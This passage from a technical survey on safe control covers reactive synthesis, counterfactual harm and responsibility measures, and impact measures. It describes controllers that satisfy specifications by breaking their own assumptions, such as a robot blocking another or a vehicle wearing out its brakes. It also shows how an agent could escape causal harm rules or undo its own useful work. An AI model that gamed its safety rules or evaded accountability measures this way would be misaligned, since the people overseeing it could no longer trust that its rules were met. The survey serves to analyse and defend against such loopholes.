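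GR(1) tools close this loophole with a *strict implication*: the controller must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Withholding a grant violates a guarantee before that happens, so it is not allowed. But if the guarantee requires a grant "eventually" instead of "in the next step", the controller can win by refusing grants again. It has not violated the guarantee at any finite moment, because the grant could still come later.

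Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises a victory provided that no player gets injured, then injures a player shortly before the end. Their table of outcomes shows that the ordinary formula permits this because it rules out only one of the four combinations of assumption and guarantee, the one where the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. The formula makes no distinction between both holding and both failing.

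### Why the search finds these strategies

Indifference alone would make such controllers possible, but Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015), in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans*, identify two features of the standard algorithm that also favour them. First, the algorithm counts a position in which the environment has no legal move as an immediate win for the controller. It finds such positions early and prefers moves that it finds early, so it may choose a dead end over progress towards the goal. Second, the algorithm lets the controller wait while an assumption is unfulfilled without checking whether the controller itself is the cause, so it treats a robot holding a door shut the same as one waiting for the door to open.

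*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes the same effect in a physical machine, a forklift that sometimes stopped and never moved again. One assumption was that its station sensor's reading would not change while it stood still, and another was that driving forward would eventually take it off a station. The forklift drove forward briefly and then stopped on the station for good, so under the first assumption, the second could not be fulfilled.

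These cases require only a search that counts a broken assumption as success, whereas the model exploitation discussed earlier requires a reward for breaking one. The search also has complete knowledge of the game, which a learning agent usually lacks, so these cases do not show how often a learning agent would find the same way to succeed.

### Detecting assumptions that the controller can break

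A designer can test for this problem before building the controller. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, add an impossible guarantee, which requires a false condition to hold infinitely often. The controller can then no longer win by meeting its guarantees, so from any position that still counts as winning, it can force an assumption to fail.

They apply this to two robots in a small workspace, where the second robot is assumed to move away eventually if the two stand side by side. The test finds positions in which the first robot can trap the second. If the assumption also counts as fulfilled whenever the robot is in the top row, none of these positions remain, and a controller for the task still exists. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem object that such exceptions can be numerous and hard to find, so adding them by hand defeats the purpose of automatic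 synthesis.

Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, build the test into a tool chain for robot software and use it to report which assumptions are responsible. They also inspect each finished controller for cycles from which it can never reach its goal. They tried different ways of specifying retries after a failure, and in six comparisons across four domains, including a quadcopter, only one way produced usable controllers every time. Another sometimes produced controllers that satisfied their specification but still entered such a cycle. The tool chain blocks a controller with a confirmed defect, but passing the inspection does not prove that the controller always leaves its environment able to meet the assumptions.

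A more radical approach changes what may count as an assumption. *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, starts from sets of environment strategies instead of sets of runs. It defines a set of runs as a proper environment specification if the set is non-empty and each run in it could result from some environment strategy whose runs all stay in the set, whatever the agent does.

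One of the smallest examples from Aminof and colleagues shows how much this excludes. It is the assumption "if the agent ever presses a button, a lamp is on from the first step onwards". A run with no button press and no light satisfies it. But an environment can guarantee the assumption only by switching the lamp on at the first step, because the agent might press the button later. No such environment could produce the run with no light, so the assumption is improper. Aminof and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the largest proper part of an assumption, which they call its core.

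Under this definition, the assumption's core is empty in the maze, because the controlled robot can block the other robot, leaving it no strategy that guarantees visits to its goals. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2018) proves that for ω-regular specifications, a broad class, an environment can ensure an assumption exactly when no controller can falsify it. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) had already required that the environment be able to satisfy the assumptions they compute.

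Majumdar and colleagues tested a maze that meets this requirement because the other robot can move two cells per round and jump over the controlled one. In this maze, the standard algorithm stopped producing controllers that block the other robot. A designer whose second robot is a real machine that cannot jump cannot use this fix. In many shared spaces, each party can obstruct the others, and a useful assumption has to rely on the parties not doing so.

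### Keeping the assumptions possible

If the controller can break an assumption that it needs, the specification can require it to keep it possible for the assumption to hold. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, by Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer, arranges such requirements in a hierarchy. It distinguishes what a controller enforces on every run from what remains reachable at every point of every run. The basic requirements can be combined in 128 ways, and removing duplicates and the trivial case leaves 14 distinct levels.

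An example with an IT provider illustrates the levels. The provider must either replace a broken computer or repair it and supply free printing materials, and the contract assumes that traffic blockades on the way to the customer eventually clear. Deliberately blocking the road and doing nothing else satisfies the contract at the lowest correct level. Sending a technician with the supplies and leaving the road clear satisfies it at a higher level, because the assumptions can still come true. Delivering a new computer with the road clear ranks higher still, because the guarantee then holds whether or not the assumptions do. Delivering a new computer while blocking the road also secures the guarantee, but it keeps the assumptions false. The hierarchy does not rank this last behaviour against the technician's visit, because it does better on the guarantee but worse on the assumptions.

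The synthesis method picks the highest achievable level and moves up whenever the environment's behaviour allows it. For full linear temporal logic this takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary synthesis does. GR(1) permits a faster method for the level that matters most here, where the controller is correct and the assumptions always remain possible to satisfy.

Majumdar and colleagues call a strategy with this second property *non-conflicting*. Let L(f) be the set of infinite runs that can occur under strategy f, L(A) the set of runs that satisfy the liveness assumptions, and pfx(L) the set of finite beginnings of runs in L. The condition is

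pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A)).

This means that at every point in a run under f, the environment can still make all the liveness assumptions come true while the controller keeps following f. The parked robot fails this test as soon as it parks, because no later move by the other robot can fulfil the assumption.

Inspecting a single run cannot show whether a strategy meets the condition. For example, both robots might stay at their starting points forever. Under the sensible strategy, this run is harmless because the other robot could set off at any time and reach its goals. A different strategy also waits while the other robot stays at its start, but permanently occupies the lower left cell once the other robot has gone up. It can produce the same motionless run, yet it is conflicting from the first step because of what would have followed if the other robot had moved. Majumdar and colleagues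 conclude that neither a rewritten GR(1) formula nor any other objective that judges runs one at a time can express the condition.

The synthesis algorithm therefore has to change. The standard algorithm computes winning positions with three nested loops. The outermost discards positions from which the controller cannot keep meeting its guarantees. The next adds positions in order of their distance from the current goal. The innermost collects positions in which the controller may wait while an assumption remains unfulfilled. Majumdar and colleagues add a fourth loop inside these. It keeps a waiting position only if some move by either player leads a step closer to progress and the controller can ensure that play either gets closer or stays among the permitted waiting positions. This lets the controller wait for a door that can open but prevents it from holding the door shut.

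The extra repetition does not raise the order of the number of steps needed in the worst case. A general method for evaluating such formulas takes about n^⌈d/2⌉ steps for n states and d alternating repetitions, which is n² for both three and four repetitions. For a game with several assumptions and guarantees, the number of steps the symbolic algorithm needs is on the order of n² times the number of assumptions times the number of guarantees. The method applies directly when every run that meets the guarantees also meets the assumptions. Otherwise, it adds the missing assumptions to the guarantees.

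The practical cost is larger, as their maze experiments show:

| Columns × rows | States, standard | States, non-conflicting | Time, standard | Time, non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | 46 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | 1,401 | under 1 s | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 5,799 | 21 s | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | 2,144 | under 1 s | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | 14,259 | under 1 s | 32 s |

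Every controller that the standard algorithm produced in this table blocks the other robot. Blocking by parking takes far fewer states than taking turns, so any method that prefers small solutions may favor it. All five mazes belong to one family designed to make blocking possible, so these results provide little evidence about how common the problem is elsewhere.

A related line of work studies *obliging games*, in which the controller must achieve its main objective whatever the environment does, while always leaving a way for the two to achieve a second objective together. These games are harder to win because the main objective no longer depends on the environment behaving well. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) gives an algorithm that is exponentially faster than earlier ones in many cases.

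### From the game graph to the worn brakes

Suppose the designer of a shield for the vehicle with worn brakes includes brake wear in the game. The environment reports the strength of the brakes at every step, and the specification assumes that they always deliver 4 m/s². Under the game's rules, however, they must deliver less after 1,000 hard stops without a service. Once that happens, no report can satisfy both the assumption and the rules. The environment has no legal move, so the standard algorithm counts the position as a win for the controller. The controller could therefore satisfy the specification by wearing out the brakes.

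A shield built as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* would have the same flaw with such a model, because its game also counts a departure from the model as a win. If the model allows no next observation after the thousandth hard stop, a departure is certain, so the shield would permit that stop.

Majumdar and colleagues' non-conflictingness does not address this, because it protects only liveness assumptions, and "the brakes always deliver 4 m/s²" is a safety assumption. The method of Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem covers both kinds. Before solving the game, it deletes every controller move that leaves the environment without a legal move, which here removes the thousandth hard stop. It then adds conditions that keep the liveness assumptions reachable. For example, if the specification assumed that a workshop services the brakes again and again, the vehicle could not win by staying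 away forever. On a maze of 32 by 32 cells with about two million positions, the method took 464 seconds, against 28 for standard synthesis.

If the game no longer counts hard stops, the brakes deliver 4 m/s² in every position, whatever the controller does. The test with the impossible guarantee detects no problem, no move leaves the environment stuck, and every liveness assumption that was reachable remains reachable. The controller therefore passes every check while the real vehicle's brakes wear out. All these remedies examine moves within a known graph, so they cannot protect an assumption built into the graph as a fixed fact.

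Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that they implicitly assume a "maximally flexible" environment. For example, the other robot in the maze might go up and then have to return to the lower left to recharge before it can reach its upper goal. Under the non-conflicting strategy, the controlled robot would by then be waiting in the passage, blocking the way back. The other robot can still fulfil the assumption about its behaviour in the graph by driving on to the upper right, but the real robot cannot do so without recharging.

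The movable-obstacle car model in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* has the same weakness in a more dangerous form. After a faulty acceleration, the environment in the model can still satisfy its assumption about the braking distance by placing the obstacle further away. The assumption is sound by the tests above, because the environment is never stuck and can always meet the assumption whatever the controller does, but a real obstacle does not move away when a car speeds up.

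Another approach is to adapt the controller while it runs, since assumptions will sometimes fail. A standard controller may abandon all its guarantees when that happens. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals, which might stop serving any aircraft once that limit is exceeded. Krishna and colleagues compute a library of strategies in advance, one for each subset of the assumptions. Each strategy is *graceful*, which means it always leaves the environment able to fulfil all the assumptions, and each secures as many guarantees as possible if only its own subset holds. At run time, monitors estimate which assumptions the environment is fulfilling, and the controller picks a strategy at random, with probabilities based on those estimates. Krishna and colleagues prove that the controller settles on the best strategy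 in the long run, and in their benchmarks it did so within a few hundred steps.

Their proof requires that the environment fulfil the same assumptions whichever graceful strategy the controller uses. This rules out an opponent in a coin-matching game who always shows the opposite side from the player's. It would also rule out many cases of agent-induced change. For example, whether the brakes keep returning to full strength may depend on how hard the vehicle uses them, even if it always leaves the workshop free to repair them. The method can learn which assumptions fail when the controller's choice of strategy doesn't affect them, but its guarantee does not cover an environment that those choices wear down.

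## How is an agent's contribution to harm written as a rule?

Designers write an agent's contribution to harm as a comparison between the actual outcome and the outcome a different choice would have produced. They do this to hold the agent responsible for violations it caused, but not for those it could not prevent.

Blaming the agent too readily can spoil its training. Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) explain in *Do No Harm* that safe reinforcement learning commonly penalises violations and raises the penalty until they stop. If some violations are unavoidable, the penalty keeps growing and learning becomes unstable. Researchers usually avoid this by starting every training run well within the safe region, but then the agent seldom visits the region's edge and may behave dangerously if it gets there. The vehicle's original rule has the opposite flaw, because it excuses the agent too readily.

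### Replaying an event with a different choice

*Counterfactual inference* is a three-step procedure for replaying an event in a structural causal model. In the vehicle example, the default policy is full braking, and the unobserved noise b is the deceleration that the brakes deliver that day. The agent starts 12 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s, accelerates for half a second, then brakes fully over the remaining 7.5 m and hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

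1. Infer the noise from what happened. Braking over 7.5 m reduced v² from 100 to 40, so b = 60/(2 × 7.5) = 4 m/s².
2. Intervene on the choice. Replace the acceleration with full braking from 12 m, and keep b at 4 m/s².
3. Recompute the outcome. The vehicle stops after 8 m, with 4 m to spare.

The agent therefore caused the whole collision. If the impact speed had been 8.4 m/s, the first step would have given b = 2 m/s², and the default policy would also have hit the obstacle, at 4 m/s. The agent would then have more than doubled the speed of a collision that would have happened anyway.

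The equations matter because transition probabilities describe what tends to follow an action but do not determine what would have followed it on this occasion (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*).

### Harm measured against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a number. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be the default action and U the utility of the person affected. The harm is

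h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over all outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. The probability comes from counterfactual inference, so it takes into account what actually happened. The maximum with zero keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit.

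Their medical example shows why averages are not enough. Half of all untreated patients die of a disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but they achieve it differently:

| | Survival | Would have died, but lives (benefit) | Would have lived, but dies (harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | – | – |
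| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

For each treatment, benefit minus harm equals the gain in survival, 30 percentage points. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds for expected utility in general. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. The researchers propose that it maximise U − λh instead, where λ determines how strongly it avoids harm. In a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

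Penalising risk instead of harm would lead to different behaviour. In another of their examples, an assistant manages an $80 investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An assistant that penalises variance never takes this option, and with enough risk aversion it reduces or cancels the investment. It treats the market's fluctuations as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return, because losses that would have occurred anyway do not count against it.

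Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes can replace the counterfactual comparison in every environment. If the person's preferences depend enough on the outcome, some change in how outcomes arise will make any such objective favour a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains after the change. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is.

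Other researchers write the rule as a penalty on the frequency of harm, or as an upper limit on it. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) impose a penalty proportional to the *harm rate*, the probability that an action turns out worse than a reference action would have. In their example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two times. Always operating gives a total outcome of 30 and harms half the patients on average. Operating only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate. Their method estimates each action's outcomes from data, but it must assume how the outcomes of two actions correlate within one patient, because no data can determine this.

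*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) limits the average harm from a system that advises a human expert. Harm occurs only if the expert would have been right without the system. The designer chooses a bound α and looks for system settings that keep the average harm below α.

### Harm measured against a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. The default utility is a level of well-being chosen to suit the situation, such as not being injured. An action harms a person if the outcome falls below this level and taking that action instead of some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

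Their test for "caused" is *actual causation*. An action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different under the alternative action, where some other variables may be held at the values they actually had. This handles cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack counts as the cause of his death.

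Whether an action counts as harm can depend on which alternative it is compared with, as a driving example shows. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its passenger, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than a collision would have. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after a collision. Compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence caused no harm, because it raised Bob's utility from 0 to 0.5. Under actual causation, it did cause harm, because if one holds fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary one, Bob would have been unhurt without the fence.

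Beckers and colleagues add that this is not *strict* harm, because doing nothing would have led to a worse outcome. But Bob claims he would have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as a third option, then the car did strictly harm him.

Beckers and colleagues point out that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, the default action can never cause harm. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction has harmed nobody. Richens and colleagues respond that someone asking whether the drug itself was harmful should use "no treatment" as the default. This gives the expected verdict, but it lets whoever asks the question choose the default, which matters if an agent can influence that choice.

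Richens and colleagues object in turn that actual causation implies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed a soldier he could not have saved.

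Triantafyllou and colleagues found related problems when they applied the same notion of causation to simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game. Their test of whether an action should be eligible as a cause takes into account the conditions under which each player chose its actions. In one version with 12 actions per game, at least two actions failed this test in most games.

The default action is more practical for a rule that a controller has to follow. Checking for actual causation is computationally hard in general, although Beckers and colleagues expect real models of harm to be small enough to check every possibility. Vaskov and colleagues chose a default policy because setting a default utility for a moving system would require analysing the system's dynamics.

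### A harm constraint for reinforcement learning

Vaskov and colleagues extend the definition by Richens and colleagues from single actions to whole runs. Let g(s) measure how badly state s violates a safety requirement, with values of zero or less for safe states. At time t, let G(π) be the worst value of g that follows under the learned policy π, with later values discounted slightly. Let G(μ) be the worst value that would follow if the default policy μ took over at time t under the inferred noise. With (z)⁺ short for max{0, z}, the harm at state sₜ is

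H(sₜ) = E[ ( G(π) − ( E[G(μ)] )⁺ )⁺ ].

The parts of the formula work as follows:

- G(π) looks at the whole future, because an action may take several steps to lead to a violation.
- E[G(μ)] averages over whatever noise is consistent with the observed step. If the noise is known exactly, there is nothing to average.
- The inner (·)⁺ discards the default policy's safety margin. If full braking would stop 4 m short of the obstacle, the learned policy may still stop 1 m short without causing harm.
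- The outer (·)⁺ discards the occasions on which the learned policy does better than the default, so they cannot make up for those on which it does worse.

The last part is the main difference from an *average treatment effect*, which compares the two policies' average results. Vaskov and colleagues also tested a constraint of that kind, E[G(π)] − (E[G(μ)])⁺ ≤ 0. An invented case shows what it misses. The default policy brakes and the learned policy swerves, in one of two equally likely situations that the vehicle cannot tell apart:

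| Situation | Violation after braking | Violation after swerving | Harm from swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road, next lane free | 2 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| Dry road, next lane blocked | 0 m | 2 m | 2 m |
| Average | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |

Swerving has an average effect of zero, so it satisfies the average constraint, but it violates the harm constraint because on dry roads it causes collisions that braking would have prevented.

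The full constraint is E[maxₜ γᵗ H(sₜ)] = 0, where γ is the discount factor and the maximum is taken over one episode (a complete run). Classical constrained reinforcement learning instead adds up the values of g, so a long stretch of safe driving can offset a crash. Adding up harms would avoid this because harm is never negative, but it would count the same crash again at every state from which the default policy could still have prevented it.

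The maximum also deals with the vehicle's original escape. In the following cases, the squared impact speed v² measures the violation, b is 4 m/s², the default policy is full braking, and discounting is left out:

| State and behaviour | v² at impact | v² under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m, 8 m/s: accelerates for one step, then brakes | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 7.5 m, 10 m/s: brakes | 40 | 40 | 0 |
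| Crate falls 5 m ahead at 8 m/s: brakes | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Crate falls 5 m ahead at 8 m/s: coasts for one step, then brakes | 56 | 24 | 32 |

The first two rows belong to the same run. At 7.5 m the harm is zero because no choice from then on adds to the damage, so the agent would be excused if the rule used only that state. Taking the maximum over the episode keeps the 40 from when the agent accelerated. In the crate cases, the agent is answerable only for what its delay adds to the unavoidable part of the impact.

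### The rover and the trailer

Vaskov and colleagues tested the constraint in two simulations. In one, a rover drives round a U-shaped corridor on a surface whose friction coefficient varies at random between 0.3 and 1. Its default policy brakes as hard as possible and steers towards the middle. In the other, a lorry parks a trailer of unknown wheelbase, and its default policy brakes hard without turning the wheel. The default policy could not avoid a violation from half of the rover's starting states and 22% of the lorry's.

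They compared ten constraints over 20,000 starting states per task. *Recall* is the share of starts safe under the default policy that were also safe under the learned one. The other figure is the probability that the learned policy caused harm. Six of the ten are:

| Constraint | Rover: recall | Rover: harm | Trailer: recall | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of violations, trained from safe starts | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
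| Probability of violation, trained from safe starts | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| No worse than the default, averaged over all starts | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Average treatment effect at each state | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Amount of harm | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Probability of harm | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.17 |

In each task, one of the harm constraints had the lowest probability of harm and at least matched the best recall. The probability version did best with the rover, where it also reached the goal safely in 99% of the runs that began in a state safe for the default policy. It did worse with the trailer because causing no harm there can require braking at exactly the maximum rate, which a policy that chooses its actions partly at random rarely does. The version that limits the amount of harm also gives credit for braking at close to that rate.

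The advantage in recall is small. With the trailer, a simple constraint on the probability of violation also reached 0.94, although its collisions were more severe. The improvement in the probability of harm is clearer, but the harm constraints train the agent to reduce that very quantity. The constraint sets the limit on harm at zero, yet the best agents still caused some in 2% and 11% of cases, so it influences what an agent learns but does not guarantee zero harm. Vaskov and colleagues did not include shields in the comparison.

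The first step of counterfactual inference, inferring the noise, was also trivial in the experiments because the simulator's equations were known and its noise was observable. The method could therefore replay each situation with exactly the same noise. A real vehicle would have to infer the noise using estimated equations. In the experiments, the method replayed four or five steps under the default policy and used a learned estimate for everything after that. This added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer.

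### Dividing responsibility among several agents

When several agents are involved, a rule also has to divide responsibility among them. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, define a *degree of responsibility* to do this. They start from a recorded run that ended in a violation and construct one counterfactual world for each combination of moment and group of agents. At that moment, the group's members take the safest available actions while the other agents repeat what they actually did. From the next moment on, every agent acts as safely as possible.

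For each group Y, u(Y) is the sum of the probabilities of a violation at each moment. An agent's contribution is how much u falls when the agent joins a group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. Dividing each agent's value by the total gives shares that add up to 1.

One of their test cases is a car that makes a U-turn and collides with an oncoming motorcycle, while a third vehicle drives on unaffected. At the critical moment, either the car or the motorcycle could have prevented the crash by stopping, so u is 1 if neither of them acts safely and 0 if at least one does. If the vehicles start acting safely one at a time, the first of these two to do so lowers u by 1, and the second doesn't change it. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each has a share of 0.5, and the third vehicle has none. In two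 other cases, a car that hits a pedestrian and a car that merges into a truck's path, one vehicle receives the whole share.

The motorcycle's half share shows a limitation of the method, which is based on who could have prevented the crash and ignores who had right of way. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out law and convention. The method also divides responsibility without measuring the total. If nobody could have prevented the violation at any recorded moment, every contribution is zero and the formula for the shares divides zero by zero. The calculation assumes known transition probabilities and grows quickly with the number of agents. Even the U-turn example, with three vehicles on eight road cells, took 88 seconds.

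Triantafyllou and colleagues consider whether an agent can reduce its own responsibility score. Under some measures, an agent's score falls if more of its actions would have had to be different to change the outcome, so it could look less responsible by making more mistakes. Their own measures rule this out.

### Responsibility for a whole strategy

De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, assess strategies instead of single actions. LTLf is a temporal logic for runs that end. The permitted environments are those that uphold a given specification whatever the agent does. For an outcome φ, they define the following:

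- *Active responsibility*: the agent's strategy brings about φ in every permitted environment, although another strategy could have avoided φ in at least one.
- *Weak passive responsibility*: in some permitted environment φ occurs, and another strategy would have avoided it there.
- *Strong passive responsibility*: the same holds, and the other strategy also avoids φ in every permitted environment where the agent's own strategy does.

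Their example is an agent that looks after a plant when it may or may not rain. The plant needs water exactly once, and any other amount is the bad outcome. An agent that never waters the plant has weak passive responsibility, because in dry weather it could have saved the plant by watering it once. But never watering works if it rains exactly once, when any watering would be too much. No other strategy works in all the cases where this one does and in others as well, so the agent has no strong passive responsibility. An agent that waters the plant both day and night always gives it too much. It has strong passive responsibility, because never watering would sometimes have worked and never been worse.

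An agent can always follow a rule against strong passive responsibility for φ. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a strategy carries no such responsibility exactly when it is a *best-effort* strategy for avoiding φ, meaning that no other strategy does at least as well in every permitted environment and better in some. Such a strategy always exists. Weak passive responsibility is often unavoidable, so an agent could break a rule against it merely by guessing the weather wrong.

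In the vehicle example, an agent whose strategy starts by accelerating at 12 m has active responsibility for the crash, because that strategy always leads to a crash and braking avoids it. If the crate falls too close for any strategy to avoid it, the agent has no responsibility of any kind for the collision. These results depend on the environment specification. In the plant example, an agent that waters in the morning has active responsibility for the plant getting water if rain is merely possible, but not if rain is certain.

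### What each definition needs as input

A designer has to supply different information for each definition:

| Definition | Dynamics | Noise model | Default | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm (Richens and colleagues) | Structural equations | Probability distribution | Action or policy | The default only |
| Harm as actual causation (Beckers and colleagues) | Structural equations | Actual values for the case in question | A utility level, not a policy | Every action in the model |
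| Harm rate (Li and colleagues) | Outcomes and transitions estimated from data | Assumed correlation between outcomes | Reference action or policy | The reference only |
| Harm constraint (Vaskov and colleagues) | Simulator equations | Observed noise, or a distribution inferred from the run | Policy for the rest of the run | The default only |
| Degree of responsibility (Niu and colleagues) | Transition probabilities for all agents together | None beyond those probabilities | Safest policy, computed from the model | Safest actions for every group of agents |
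| Strategic responsibility (De Giacomo and colleagues) | Logical specification of the environment | None | None | Every strategy |

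## Can the agent escape a causal rule through the causal model?

A causal rule holds the agent responsible only if the default policy would have done better, so the agent escapes responsibility whenever the default policy appears to do just as badly. This can happen in three ways. The agent may damage the environment first, so that the default policy also fails when it starts from the damaged state. The causal model may leave out the mechanism behind the damage, so that its effects look like bad luck. Or the outcomes may be partly random, in which case several causal models can fit the same data but differ on what the default policy would have achieved.

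### Damage done before the comparison starts

The vehicle's hard stops have worn its brakes down from 4 m/s² to 2 m/s². In this example, the default policy is a careful driver who covers the same route at the same speeds. This driver causes no wear in ordinary stops, because he slows early and gently, and he brakes fully in an emergency. As before, the agent brakes fully from 8 m/s at 8 m from an obstacle and hits it at 5.7 m/s. From the same state, with the same worn brakes, the careful driver would also brake fully and hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s, so the harm measured from this state is zero.

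If the comparison instead starts before the first hard stop, the careful driver reaches the same spot with brakes that still deliver 4 m/s² and stops in exactly 8 m. If the squared impact speed again measures the violation, the agent's harm is 32. The comparison detects this harm only if the causal model includes brake wear, because otherwise gentle driving makes no difference to the brakes. It must also extend far enough ahead to include the crash.

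In principle, the harm constraint of Vaskov and colleagues covers distant harms, because it takes the largest harm at any state in the episode and follows the consequences of each state indefinitely. But their rover's episodes lasted only 50 seconds (100 steps of half a second), and each new environment had a newly drawn friction coefficient, so nothing the rover did to the surface could carry over. Discounting shortens the horizon further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash five minutes away counts for about 0.24% of its full size. This horizon is adequate for studying collisions that develop within seconds, but far too short to cover brakes that wear out over months.

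A longer horizon needs a different default policy. The rover's default policy brakes as hard as possible, which is sensible for a comparison over a few seconds. But over a month, a vehicle that stops and stays there has no accidents. The agent would then be responsible for every later collision, even one with a crate that falls off a lorry too close for anyone to stop. The default policy needs to perform the task, like the careful driver, and someone has to decide how careful that driver is.

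The harm rate that Li and colleagues use has the shortest horizon, because it compares only the immediate outcomes of the chosen action and a reference action in the current state. While the brakes still work, a hard stop saves time and hurts nobody at that moment. When the crash comes, the reference action does no better. The harm rate is therefore zero at every step, even if the state records the wear exactly. The agent still has some reason to avoid the crash, because it lowers the total outcome that the method maximises, but the harm penalty gives it no additional reason.

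### Baselines in impact measures

Research on side effects faces the same choice of what to compare with. An *impact measure* is a penalty for changing the environment more than a task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide it into a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state s deviates from it. At each step the agent receives r − β·d(s; s′), where r is the task reward and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines. The column on worn brakes applies their definitions to the vehicle, assuming that the model contains wear:

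| Baseline | State used for comparison | Penalty for worn brakes | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | All the wear, at every step | The agent prevents changes that it did not cause |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | All the wear, at every step | The agent may undo its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | Only the latest stop's wear, once | It misses delayed effects unless the designer adds simulated futures |

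Two of their small test environments illustrate the problems. In one, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once someone has eaten the dish, the starting state can no longer be reached, so an agent with the starting-state baseline takes the dish off the belt. In the other, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off a belt and break. With the inaction baseline, the intact vase counts as a deviation, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

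The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it for this reason, and lists as another advantage that doing nothing incurs no penalty.

Comparing states only one step ahead can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate the agent doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the two futures. They also propose measuring deviation by *relative reachability*, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states. This measure would register each hard stop, because the stop weakens the brakes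 and the vehicle can no longer stop in as short a distance.

The wear from a single stop is tiny, so it matters whether the small penalties add up to the penalty for the total wear. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives a condition under which they do. It proposes charging an AI agent a kind of insurance premium for each action with outside effects. If E is the accumulated exposure to loss and an action adds ΔE, the charge is Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E), where Φ is an increasing function. When the charges are summed over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave Φ(E at the end) − Φ(E at the start). A thousand small steps therefore incur the same total charge as one large step that adds the same exposure.

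For the vehicle, E would be the total wear. But the cancellation measures the risk correctly only if E, together with a record of outside conditions, contains everything about the past that affects future losses. Otherwise, as Chen notes, an agent can lower its bill by choosing the order of its actions. Chen also has the contract fix the default action in advance (such as saving a draft rather than sending an email), so that the operator cannot pick a convenient default after seeing the charge. However, someone could still make a good default perform badly.

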